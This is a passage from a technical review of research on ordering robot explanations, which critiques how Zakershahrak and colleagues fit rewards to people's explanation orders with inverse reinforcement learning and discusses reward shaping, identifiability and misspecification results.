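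Members of the same group also tried spreading an explanation over the course of the task. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Mark, who has run out of coffee beans, has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, and has a broken-down car. A voice assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, the meeting when it suggests a light breakfast, and the car when it is time to call a taxi, instead of telling him everything when he wakes up.

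The method finds the first step where the robot's plan differs from the plan the listener expects. Just before that step, the robot tells the listener enough facts to remove the difference, and the method then looks for the next difference. The method has three versions.

- **Matching the plan so far.** The listener's expected plan must agree with everything the robot has done up to this point. A later fact could make an earlier action look wrong, so the method searches backwards from the robot's full model for facts that avoid this. The search is slow, and in practice the researchers used a faster forward search that backtracks when it runs into trouble.
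- **Matching the next action.** Only the robot's next action has to make sense. This suits listeners who are too busy to look back.
- **Matching any best plan.** The listener may have several equally good plans, and the robot explains only if none of them starts the way its own does.

On ten standard planning problems, each instalment averaged 1 to 1.7 facts, while the smallest complete explanations contained 3 to 6 facts at once.

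The researchers also ran a study in which people supervised a simulated Mars rover and flagged any questionable actions. Only 2 of its 30 actions were out of place. People who heard the whole explanation at the start flagged 7.3 actions on average, and those who heard one of the three online versions flagged about 5. People who heard the explanation split at random flagged 8.8, so smaller pieces do not help if they come at the wrong time. The researchers discarded the responses of people who failed to identify the two bad actions, so the study shows that well-timed explanations reduce false alarms but cannot show whether they help people catch real errors.

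There is no learned reward in this method. It simply tries to keep each instalment small and relevant.

### Explaining at several levels of detail

In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) drop the rule of one fact at a time and have the robot group related facts under an "intent". In their earthquake example, a power cut has activated a PIN pad on one door and put the lift out of service. The robot first says that the power is out, and gives the details only if the person still can't see why its plan differs from theirs.

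The standard reinforcement learning tool for this is an option, a high-level action made up of smaller ones. The task has ten possible changes, which can be combined in 1,024 ways, but only five intents, which can be combined in 32. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so with discounting the best explanation has the fewest steps. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say that they also learned a reward for the intents from people's explanations, but the algorithm they present is ordinary reinforcement learning rather than IRL.

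Over ten scenarios, the robot gave 4.3 explanations on average, against 9 for progressive explanations and 9.3 for the online method. Some of that reduction comes from how explanations are counted, because one intent can cover several facts. Based on 54 usable responses, the reported accuracy was 94 per cent, against 78 for progressive explanations and 87 for the online method. The accuracy result is harder to interpret, because the paper describes it both as agreement with people's responses and as a measure of how well people judged the robot's plan.

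### Later work on order

Later research found that order can also matter outside robot plans. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background how to merge two sorted lists and how to sort a list from scratch. Merging is a step in an efficient way of sorting, and people understood the material better when they learned it first.

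In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), the order of two explanations made no meaningful difference to how people revised their decisions. But both explanations appeared on the screen together, one above the other, so the result is weak evidence about facts presented one at a time.

Researchers also disagree about what a good order should achieve. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) choose each of a robot's statements by its information gain, or how much it improves the listener's estimate of the robot's goal and plan. Their warehouse robot starts with "I will grab a red circle", whereas a robot describing its plan in order starts by saying that it will drive to the central corridor. Progressive explanation penalizes large changes in the listener's plan, while this method seeks large changes in the listener's beliefs.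 Choosing by information gain makes more sense when the listener needs to understand the goal quickly, and progressive explanation when there is a lot to take in.

Some systems track the listener's state as they explain, instead of assuming it is known. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to choose each explanation according to the listener's current understanding. Its experiments with people suggest that this may work better than choosing at random. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) also treats explaining as an MDP, for teaching the board game Quarto. Its program uses the listener's feedback to estimate expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to ask questions, then builds a new MDP from the updated estimates. It adapted well to five simulated listeners, but real listeners are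 much less predictable.

The best order may also differ from person to person. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, gave 122 people recommendations for events such as a film or a concert, each with six sentences of explanation, and varied only the order of the sentences. Participants had already written about four other situations, from which a program worked out which kinds of information they gave most weight to, such as price or travel. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of comprehension questions correctly when the sentences followed their own priorities, compared with 63.9 per cent when the order was based on everyone else's.

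This large difference is a problem for any method that pools many people's explanations into a single reward, as Zakershahrak and colleagues did. A concert recommendation does not require the listener to revise a plan step by step, so the difference may be smaller for planning tasks. But even a reward that fits the average explainer very well could produce a poor order for a particular listener.

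## Fitting the reward to people's explanations and testing it

Zakershahrak and colleagues fitted their reward to the orders in which people presented facts, then used it to order explanations for other people. They posted the work as a preprint in 2020 and published it at a robotics conference in 2021, with changes that affect what the results mean.

### The probability of an order

A recorded explanation has the form M₀, f₁, M₁, …, fₙ, Mₙ. Here M₀ is the listener's model at the start, f₁ is the first fact, M₁ is the model after hearing it, and so on. The explainer supplies only the facts, and the researchers fill in the models. The reward for a step is a weighted sum of reward features, which depend on the models before and after the fact:

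ρ(M, M′) = θ₁φ₁(M, M′) + … + θₖφₖ(M, M′)

The reward of a whole explanation is the sum over its steps. Because they expected people's explanations to be noisy, Zakershahrak and colleagues fitted the weights with maximum-entropy IRL:

P(explanation) = exp(total reward) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible explanation for the same scenario. Each scenario has its own facts and therefore its own Z, but all scenarios share one set of weights. Ziebart and colleagues pooled taxi trips to different destinations in the same way.

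Pooling assumes that all explainers have the same preferences. If half of them strongly preferred one order and the other half preferred the reverse, the fitted weights could be close to zero, as if nobody had a preference.

### Fitting the gate example

Suppose 15 people explain to the listener at the site that gates A, B and C are blocked. Eight choose an order that changes his plan once, six choose an order that changes it twice, and one chooses the order that changes it three times. The reward has one feature, the number of plan changes, with weight θ.

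The explanations cause an average of 23/15, or about 1.53, plan changes. With θ = 0, all six orders are equally likely, and the expected number of changes under the model is 11/6, or about 1.83. The gradient is the observed average minus the expected number, which is −0.30. Adding the full gradient to θ gives θ = −0.30, which lowers the expected number to 1.70 and makes the next gradient −0.16. Repeating this step converges to θ = −ln 2, or about −0.69, where the expected number equals the observed average.

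| Plan changes | Number of orders | exp(reward) of each order | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 8/15 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6/15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/15 |

The two orders with one plan change have eight explanations in total, or four each on average. The three orders with two changes have six, or two each on average, and the only order with three changes has one. The preference for fewer changes is therefore stronger than the totals of eight and six suggest. Each additional change halves an order's average number of explanations, which corresponds to a weight of −ln 2.

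The model matches the data exactly only because the example has convenient numbers. A model with one weight can always match the average here, but it may not match the individual counts. If the counts had been ten, two and three, the average would still be 23/15 and the weight −ln 2. The model would then predict that one person chose the order with three changes, when three people had chosen it.

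The estimate of θ is also quite uncertain because it comes from only fifteen explanations. Its standard error is about 0.42, so an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −1.5 to 0.1. This interval just includes zero, the value θ would have if people chose their orders at random.

### Counting pairs of listener models

Listing every order is easy with three facts but not with ten, so Zakershahrak and colleagues adapted the backward and forward passes of the 2008 algorithm. That algorithm computes how often a person is expected to be in each state. The effort a fact takes depends on what the listener believed before and after hearing it, so the new version computes how often each pair of successive models is expected to occur. If the listener always believes the explainer, each pair is a particular fact told at a particular point.

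Write μₜ(M, M′) for the probability that step *t* takes the listener from M to M′. The probabilities for the next step are

μₜ₊₁(M, M′) = Σ_f Σ_M″ μₜ(M″, M) P(f|M) P(M′|M, f)

The first factor is the probability that the previous step brought the listener from some earlier model M″ to M. The second is the probability that the explainer now tells fact *f*, and the third is the probability that this fact changes the listener's model to M′. Adding up μₜ over all steps gives the expected frequency of each pair. Multiplying these frequencies by the pairs' reward features gives the expected totals for the gradient.

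At the gates there are twelve possible pairs, and seven of them involve a change of plan.

| Gates he knows are blocked | Next fact | Change of plan | Frequency at θ = 0 | Frequency at θ = −ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A to B | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| A | B | B to C | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| B | A | A to C | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| C | A | A to B | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| A and B | C | C to D | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| A and C | B | B to D | 0.33 | 0.27 |
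| B and C | A | A to D | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Total | | | 1.83 | 1.53 |

The totals are the same expected numbers of plan changes as before, but this calculation gives them without listing any complete order. As θ falls, the explainer becomes more likely to leave gate A until last. The frequency in the last row rises from a third to more than half, while the other six fall.

Zakershahrak and colleagues estimated some of these frequencies from sampled explanations. Their escape-room task had seven possible danger zones, and so at most 128 listener models. If all seven zones were dangerous, an explainer could report them in 5,040 orders, but there would be only 448 pairs to count, so the researchers could also have calculated these frequencies exactly.

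The printed formula for the gradient probably contains a mistake. It sums the expected features only over pairs that occur in the recorded explanations, when it should include every possible pair. If nobody had reported gate A and then gate B, the model would still give that step some probability, and leaving it out would make the expected number of plan changes too low. The formula for the likelihood does include every possible explanation, so the mistake may be only in the notation.

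### Finding the best order

Once the weights are known, the program must find the order with the highest total reward. Zakershahrak and colleagues used uniform-cost search, a standard method that keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest total penalty. The fitted gate reward subtracts ln 2 for each plan change. Reporting B and C first, in either order, doesn't change the plan, and reporting A then changes it once, for a total penalty of ln 2. The orders B, C, A and C, B, A therefore tie for first place.

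The reward can also order explanations for a listener whom none of the 15 people had in mind, such as the one who parked by gate C and prefers C, then A, B and D. Copying the popular orders would make him change his plan twice. The program instead puts C last, so he changes his plan only once.

This works because the program has the listener's parking location. The method also assumes that the 15 explainers were trying to avoid plan changes. If they left A until last because it is the most important gate, a reward based on plan changes fits their behaviour but leads to the wrong advice about the new listener.

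### The escape room

Zakershahrak and colleagues collected the explanations in an escape-room task set in a damaged nuclear plant, which is drawn as a maze. A person inside has to get from the start to an exit as fast as possible, passing through one of several lettered cells. Seven marked places may now be dangerous. Someone outside knows which of them are dangerous, but can report only one at a time because communication is limited.

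The researchers designed eight scenarios with different combinations of dangers. They used five for training and three for testing, and made sure the test scenarios included dangers absent from training.

For the training scenarios, the researchers recruited 35 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each played the person outside. To create urgency, the instructions said that the person inside was desperate to escape. The researchers also asked which route the person inside would take if every marked place were safe. They kept 21 responses after using the answers to filter out participants who had not understood the task.

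The reward had three plan distances and four map position features, which compare the place being reported with the places already reported. Two of these features are the largest and smallest differences in column, and the other two are the same for rows. For example, if the listener knows about dangers in columns 2 and 5 and the explainer now reports one in column 6, the largest column difference is four and the smallest is one. The researchers also tried giving each danger its own feature, but found that these features mattered less.

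The preprint and the 2021 version both report 35 participants and 21 usable responses, but they use different features and give different weights.

| Reward feature | Weight in preprint | Weight in 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Action distance | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Levenshtein distance | – | 0.46 |
| Cost distance | −0.02 (squared) | 0.04 |
| Smallest column difference | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Smallest row difference | 0.81 | 0.41 |
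| Largest column difference | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Largest row difference | 0.87 | 0.39 |

The preprint has no Levenshtein distance, squares the cost distance, and defines the action distance differently, so its two plan distances aren't directly comparable with those of the 2021 version.

Zakershahrak and colleagues normalised both sets of weights. In the preprint, the largest weight is 1. In the 2021 version, the squares of the weights add up to about 1 (our calculation). Normalising does not change which order is best, but it discards how consistently people preferred that order. In the gate example, a normalised weight would be −1 whether each additional plan change halved an order's popularity or divided it by ten.

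The researchers took the large weights on action distance and Levenshtein distance as confirmation that listeners understand an explanation gradually, in a way that depends on what they have already heard. They also concluded that cost matters less, although the size of its weight depends on the units in which the program measures cost.

This goes further than the data allow. The weights describe the orders that explainers chose, and nobody had yet measured listeners' effort. The explainers may have been right about what is easy to follow, but they may also have had other reasons for their choices. The paper also gives no margins of error, and seven weights are a lot to estimate from 21 responses, especially when some features measure nearly the same thing.

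The position features also have substantial weights, between 0.35 and 0.41 in the 2021 version. They make sense only for dangers on a map, so more than half of the features could not transfer to a task such as explaining a change of schedule. The preprint suggests that the plan distances could be used to order explanations in similar tasks. That is plausible, but the researchers only fitted the reward to escape-room explanations and tested it on new scenarios in the same maze.

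The first hypothesis in the 2021 version is that the method can learn to predict the order people prefer, and Zakershahrak and colleagues write that their results verified this. But the test with listeners measured how people responded to the program's orderings and did not compare them with orderings that new explainers chose.

### Do the weights favour plan changes or penalise them?

The paper uses the symbol ρ both for effort, which it minimises, and for the reward in its fitting formulas, which it maximises.

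The published weights are positive. If they are weights on a reward, as the formulas imply, the explainers preferred orders that changed the listener's plan more. At the gates, every change of plan has an action distance of 2 and a Levenshtein distance of 2, so each change would add 2 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.46 = 1.8 to the total, leaving aside the position features. The cost distance adds the same amount to every order. Maximising the total selects A, B, C, which changes the listener's plan three times, while minimising it selects B, C, A or C, B, A, which each change it once.

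The researchers clearly intended plan changes to count as effort. In the 2019 forerunner of this work, Zhang and Zakershahrak chose plan distances by hand and minimised them. In one of their examples, a person's planned route through a maze is blocked. Two other routes are clear, but the person believes that they are blocked too. The program mentions the route that changes the plan less. With a positive reward for plan changes, it would mention the other one.

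The search method also fits this reading. Uniform-cost search is guaranteed to find the best solution only if no step has a negative cost. Positive weights on effort meet this condition, but positive weights on a reward become negative costs. Adding the same constant to every step could avoid the problem without changing the ranking when all the orders have the same number of facts, but the paper does not mention doing this.

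According to the preprint, each of the first four facts in the learned order changed the listener's plan, while in the other orders these facts might or might not change it. This is evidence against a penalty on plan changes, since a program with such a penalty would be expected to avoid them where it could. Zakershahrak and colleagues also say that their method puts the important facts first. The 2021 version describes the learned order differently, as one in which the listener's plan moves more smoothly towards the final plan.

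Explainers could plausibly favour early plan changes. If you see someone heading for a burning gate, you will probably mention that gate first, even if he then has to change his plan again. The participants had also been told that the person inside was desperate to get out. Zhang and Zakershahrak had suggested that people may prefer larger changes near the beginning of an explanation.

The researchers may have reversed the sign when they printed the weights, or they may have used the formulas exactly as written. Checking the recorded explanations or the program would show which. Until then, the weights suggest that plan changes matter to explainers, but we can't tell whether explainers seek or avoid them.

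### Workload with three different orders

The test with listeners does not depend on the sign, because it evaluates the orders that the program produced. The researchers recruited 163 new participants to play the person inside the plant and used 87 of their responses. Participants received the dangers one at a time, in the learned order, a random order or a third order, and had four minutes to give the best safe route to the exit. The researchers discarded the responses of people who took longer or failed a check question.

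The participants then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire originally developed for aviation. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, lists its six scales as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. In the original version, each person also picks the scale in each pair that contributes more to workload, and these choices determine how much each scale counts. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found that neither was consistently better.

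The table below gives the average scores, where a lower score means less workload. The column of plain averages is calculated here from the other four scales.

| Order | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Plain average | Reported overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 25.9 | 47.9 | 41.9 |
| Random | 63.1 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
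| Third order | 57.4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |

The learned order has the lowest score on every scale. For the overall score, the preprint gives p-values of 0.037 against the random order and 0.016 against the third order, so both differences are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

However, the overall scores do not match the individual ones. The 2021 version describes the overall score as an equally weighted sum that excludes performance, but the four printed scales average 47.9 for the learned order, 54.5 for the random order and 59.5 for the third order. By these averages, the learned order still comes first, but its lead over the random order shrinks from 10.5 points to 6.6, and its lead over the third order from 16.4 to 11.6.

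Unequal weights shared by all participants cannot explain the reported scores. Frustration would have to make up at least 43 per cent of the total to produce the score for the learned order, but no more than 37 per cent to produce the score for the random order. Weights that each participant chose individually could explain the scores, but then the description "equally weighted" would be wrong.

Another possibility is that the overall score includes physical demand, which the paper does not report. The missing scores would then have to be about 18 for the learned order, 44 for the random order and 54 for the third order. Such large differences in physical demand seem unlikely, because people read the same kind of messages on a screen in all three orders.

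It is unclear where the overall score comes from, and therefore what its p-values mean. The printed scales lack measures of spread, so readers cannot repeat the significance test on the plain averages.

Leaving out a scale also affects comparisons with other studies. Hart found 12 articles that had dropped scales and recommends checking that a modified questionnaire still works before relying on it. Leaving out physical demand is understandable for an online task, but the paper does not explain why it was left out.

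The performance scores are 90.7 for the learned order, 89.1 for the random order and 85.0 for the third order, and Zakershahrak and colleagues treat the highest as the best. Lower scores are normally better on this scale. Inclusive Interaction Lab's *RAW-NASA-TLX Questionnaire*, for example, labels the low end "perfect" and the high end "failure". The researchers presumably reversed the scale, because most participants found a correct route and are unlikely to have rated themselves close to failure.

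Mental demand is probably the scale closest to what the reward is supposed to measure. On this scale, the learned order is nearly 7 points better than the random order, but only 1.2 points better than the third order. Most of its advantage over the third order comes from the time pressure, effort and frustration scales.

The questionnaire covers the whole task, so it can show that one order of facts is easier than another, but not that the effort of each step follows the learned reward. Persiani and Hellström came closer to a step-by-step measurement in their study of a warehouse robot that describes its plan. They showed participants one statement at a time, asked questions along the way, and told them to be fast and accurate. Participants did well early on when the most informative statements came first. They needed half of the plan to do equally well with a second order and almost all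 of it with the third. In a similar design, listeners in the escape room could have given their current route after every fact, which would also have shown whether they change their plans as they go.

### Correct plans

Hart points out that someone may do well at a difficult task only by working unacceptably hard, so it is useful to measure both workload and performance. Zakershahrak and colleagues also counted how many participants gave a correct, safe route.

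| Order | Correct plans | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 96.3% |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 85.4% |
| Third order | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |

The researchers conclude that the learned order improved performance, but they give no significance test for these numbers. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the learned order against the random order and about 0.02 for the learned order against the third order (both calculated here).

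The difference from the random order could therefore easily be due to chance. Only one of the 27 people with the learned order gave a wrong route, compared with the roughly four expected at the random group's error rate. That is encouraging, but the groups are too small to reliably detect a difference of 11 percentage points. The evidence against the third order is stronger, although it comes from only 12 people.

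The exclusions are a more serious problem. The researchers discarded 76 of 163 responses (47 per cent), including some from people who ran out of time. A confusing explanation is likely to slow people down, so the discarded responses may include many from people for whom an order worked badly.

The remaining groups also differ greatly in size, and the paper does not report how many people started in each. If the researchers divided the participants equally, about 54 started with each order, and the exclusions left half of those with the learned order, nearly 90 per cent of those with the random order and 22 per cent of those with the third. If the groups started out unequal, the exclusions may have been more even. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included everyone who started and counted late answers as failures.

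### What was the third order?

The two versions of the paper describe the third order differently. In the preprint, the program sorts the dangers by their Manhattan distance from the starting point, meaning the number of squares across plus the number of squares up or down. In the 2021 version, the program finds the order with the same learning method but uses only the four position features. The results are identical in both versions, and the 2021 tables still label this order "Manhattan".

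If the second description is right, both orders came from learned rewards and only one reward included plan distances, so the better results would suggest that the plan distances helped. If the first is right, the third order was simply a sort by distance, and the comparison shows only that the learned order beat one hand-made rule.

The label and the earlier description both suggest a sort by distance. The results also suggest this, though less strongly, because a reward fitted to people's own explanations would have to be quite misleading to do worse than a random order, while an unfitted rule could easily do so. If that reading is right, the study doesn't test whether plan distances improve the explanations, and the position features alone might have done just as well.

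### A later comparison

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama later used progressive explanations as a baseline for their method of grouping related facts. In their earthquake task, a robot explained its plan and participants pointed out any actions that seemed questionable. The researchers had deliberately inserted some random actions, so 3 of the 36 actions were out of place.

Participants flagged an average of 7.2 actions with progressive explanations, 4.7 when the robot spread its explanations over the task, and 3.2 when it grouped related facts. At least four of the seven flags in the progressive condition were therefore false alarms.

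The study has no results for a random order, so it does not show whether choosing a good order reduced false alarms. It does suggest that the timing and grouping of facts can matter more than their order. A reward learned from people who are allowed to report only one fact at a time cannot capture this, because those people never get to choose whether to combine facts or wait.

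## Why several rewards fit the same explanations

The escape-room weights come from only 21 people, so a larger study would estimate them more precisely. But some uncertainty would remain no matter how many explanations the researchers collected, because different rewards can predict exactly the same orders.

### Moving reward from one step to another

Give every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step from *s* to *s′* as follows:

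R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In reward shaping, the agent gains a state's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes a trajectory's total discounted reward only by −Φ(starting state). This change is the same for every policy from that starting state, so their ranking stays the same.

In the example of the woman walking home, suppose the high street has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the reward for heading to the high street rises from −2 to 7, and the reward for walking along it falls by 10. The value of the route is then 7 + 0.9 × (−20 − 10*c*) = −11 − 9*c*, the same as before. Under the new reward, she seems to enjoy setting off for the high street and to dislike being there much more than she did under the old one, but we could not tell the two rewards apart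 from any record of her walks.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other addition to a reward guarantees this in every environment, as Skalse (2025) reports in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### What noisy choices determine

An observer learns more from people who choose noisily than from people who always take the best action, because the frequencies of their choices show how strong their preferences are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. They assume that the person follows the causal version of the maximum-entropy model, and that the observer knows every action probability π(a|s) perfectly. With the noise level set to 1, the rewards that fit are

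R(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where *v* can be any function of the state. The last two terms are a shaping term with Φ = −v, so the data determine the reward except for shaping. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 and so provide only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* rewards free.

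Suppose the cat that moves between the kitchen and the sitting room now chooses the sitting room 75 per cent of the time, wherever it is. One explanation is that it likes going there, which earns ln 3, or 1.10 points, more than going to the kitchen. Another is that it likes being there, and each hour in the sitting room is worth 1.22 points more than an hour in the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, both explanations predict 75 per cent.

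Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under a second discount factor is usually enough to identify the reward. A less patient cat with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 would still choose the sitting room 75 per cent of the time if it liked going there, but only 65 per cent if it liked being there. Observing the original cat in a sufficiently different environment is also enough. If a sticking door kept it in the kitchen, or sent it back there, on half of its attempts to reach the sitting room, the two explanations would predict 75 and 63 per cent respectively. In both cases, the old and new observations together determine the reward up to a constant.

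The two situations have to differ enough for their predictions to be told apart. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the predictions for the second cat would be 75 and 74.8 per cent, and telling them apart would take well over 100,000 observed moves. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, so changing the environment is more practical.

Cao and colleagues also show that a single environment can be enough when the task has a fixed end and the reward does not change over time. This requires a step at which the person could be in any state. Explanations do not meet this condition (derived here), because a listener who has heard two facts is always at step two. The observer can therefore never compare the same listener's model at different distances from the end.

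### Using the reward in a changed environment

Ambiguity matters only if it affects what the observer wants to do with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the changes to a reward that would not show up in a given kind of data with the changes that would not matter for a given use. Noisy choices are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, because every reward that fits them has the same optimal policies.

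Rewards that fit the same choices can predict different ones when the environment changes. Besides shaping, an observer of noisy choices cannot determine how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because only the average affects behaviour. The walker finds the park gate open on 80 per cent of the evenings she goes there. Adding 1 point when it is open and subtracting 4 when it is locked changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If the council starts locking the gate half the time, the same change lowers the average by 1.5 points. A walker with *c* = 1.5 would still choose the park, which is better for her by 1.15 points, but an observer using the altered reward would predict that she switches.

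Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever transition probabilities differ between the environment that produced the data and a new one, a reward that fits the data perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as the reward for explanations does. For example, if every listener in the data believed every fact, the data contain no information about the effort of hearing a fact and doubting it.

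### Choosing tasks that reveal the reward

An observer who can set the tasks can identify the reward much more precisely. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose unknown reward stays the same across many tasks, each of which adds a known reward of its own. In the simplest design, the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state worth 0, and the observer adds a known bonus for staying. The unknown reward plus the bonus must be at least 0 if the person stays and at most 0 if the person leaves. If each bonus splits the remaining range in half, ten tasks narrow a reward between −1 and 1 to within about 0.001. One task can test all the states at once.

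The problem is harder when the observer cannot choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues' algorithm proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects it only if it is worse than the best policy by more than ε. With *d* unknown weights, the person makes at most 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) corrections. This is about 520 for seven weights, as in the escape room, and ε = 0.1. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of corrections that grows at least in proportion to *d*.

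These results assume that people always act optimally, but explainers do not. The principle still applies to them, because a researcher can design scenarios in which the candidate rewards predict different orders. Amin and colleagues note that changing only the environment, with no bonus, can also work.

### Weights that the order of facts cannot reveal

In maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of each order is proportional to exp(total reward). If a reward feature has the same total in every order, it multiplies all of these values by the same factor, which cancels out of the probabilities. No number of explanations can then reveal the feature's weight. The following applications to explanations are derived in this report.

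Suppose each fact has its own feature, which is 1 when the explainer tells that fact and 0 otherwise. If every explainer tells the same facts, each feature totals 1 whatever the order. The preprint of *Order Matters* reports that features for individual dangers mattered less than the other features. If participants reported all the dangers, these features could not have affected the predictions, however much people cared about particular dangers.

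In the example of the blocked gates, suppose gates A, B, C and D now take 10, 12, 13 and 17 minutes. The listener's best plan takes 10 minutes at the start and 17 at the end.

| Order of facts | Cost of best plan after each fact | Changes in cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12, 13, 17 | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 12, 12, 17 | 2 + 0 + 5 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 10, 13, 17 | 0 + 3 + 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 10, 12, 17 | 0 + 2 + 5 | 7 |
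| B, C, A | 10, 10, 17 | 0 + 0 + 7 | 7 |
| C, B, A | 10, 10, 17 | 0 + 0 + 7 | 7 |

As before, each fact can only make the best plan slower, so the total is always the final cost minus the initial cost. The cost distance is therefore a shaping term with γ = 1, and its potential is the cost of the best plan. The total stays the same even if some explainers leave out dangers that don't matter, because every complete explanation ends with the same best plan.

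The escape room has this structure, since reporting a danger can only close a route. The gradient for the weight on cost distance is therefore zero from the start, which gives the fitting procedure no basis for changing the weight. Zakershahrak and colleagues noticed that this weight was much lower than in their scavenger hunt, and suggested that in such a simple task a rise in cost does not necessarily take more effort to understand. That may be true, but the weight of 0.04 is not evidence for it, because the weight would have been just as uninformative if explainers had cared only about cost. The 0.04 could come from the starting value or from the probable mistake in the printed gradient formula.

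The preprint used the square of the change in cost, which depends on the order. Its weight of −0.02 could therefore contain some information. The weight is small, but squared costs can be large, so it can still have a large effect.

A scenario that also opens an option would make it possible to learn the weight on cost distance. Suppose the listener wrongly believes that a fifth gate, which costs 8 minutes, is locked. The explainer must report that A is blocked and that the fifth gate is open. Mentioning A first takes the cost from 10 to 12 to 8, a total change of 6. In the other order, the cost falls from 10 to 8 and stays there, a total change of 2. Explainers who prefer smaller cost changes would choose the second order.

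Two of the escape-room features duplicate each other. Escape-room plans have two actions, like those at the gates, so every change of plan again has an action distance of 2 (as the 2021 version defines it) and a Levenshtein distance of 2. The data can therefore determine only the sum of the two weights, and the published weights of 0.44 and 0.46 fit the explanations no better than 0.90 and 0 would. Gradient ascent from equal starting values would divide the sum about equally, which is consistent with the published weights.

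The scavenger hunt has a more serious version of this problem. Its task-specific features record the listener's model before and after a fact. If every such pair of models has its own feature, these features can reproduce any plan distance exactly, since a plan distance is also one number per pair. Moving all the weight from the plan distances to the pair features, or back, would then leave every prediction unchanged. Zakershahrak and colleagues took the large weights on plan distances in this task as a sign that people revise their plans while they listen, and built the escape room to investigate further. Those weights may only reflect which of several equally good solutions the fitting procedure happened to reach.

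This ambiguity does not prevent good predictions. In the scavenger hunt, Zakershahrak and colleagues fitted the reward to 66 explanations, then compared the program's orders with 27 explanations that other participants gave for new scenarios. The program matched 23 of them, or 85 per cent. Unlike the escape-room test with listeners, this test checked whether the method could predict explainers' preferences. The result is good evidence that people share some preferences about order, but it does not show which features those preferences depend on.

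### A wrong model of the person

The discussion so far assumes that the observer's model of how people choose is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when it is wrong. Assuming unlimited data, they find that the consequences depend on the model.

- **Optimal choice.** If the observer assumes that people always choose optimally, no error in that assumption is safe.
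- **Noisy choice by action.** Ramachandran and Amir's model still gives a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the person's most frequent actions are the best ones.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the noise level is the sole mistake. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds, the error in the noise level may differ from one reward to another.

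This first analysis counted any difference in how two rewards rank policies, however small, as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They found that getting the discount factor or the transition probabilities even very slightly wrong can lead to an error of 0.5 or more, and at 0.5 two rewards are nearly unrelated.

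Shaping explains how a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can badly distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person's γ is 0.9 and their reward includes a shaping term whose potentials run into the thousands. The term has no effect on their behaviour. But if an observer assumes γ = 0.89, the term does not cancel completely, because each arrival in a state s′ leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′), which is 10 points for a potential of 1,000. The observer must then add other rewards to explain why the person ignores these points.

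This is a worst case, and few people are likely to have such a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. A weighted sum of seven features is a severe restriction, so the escape-room fit is probably less fragile than the theorems imply, provided those features capture what explainers care about.

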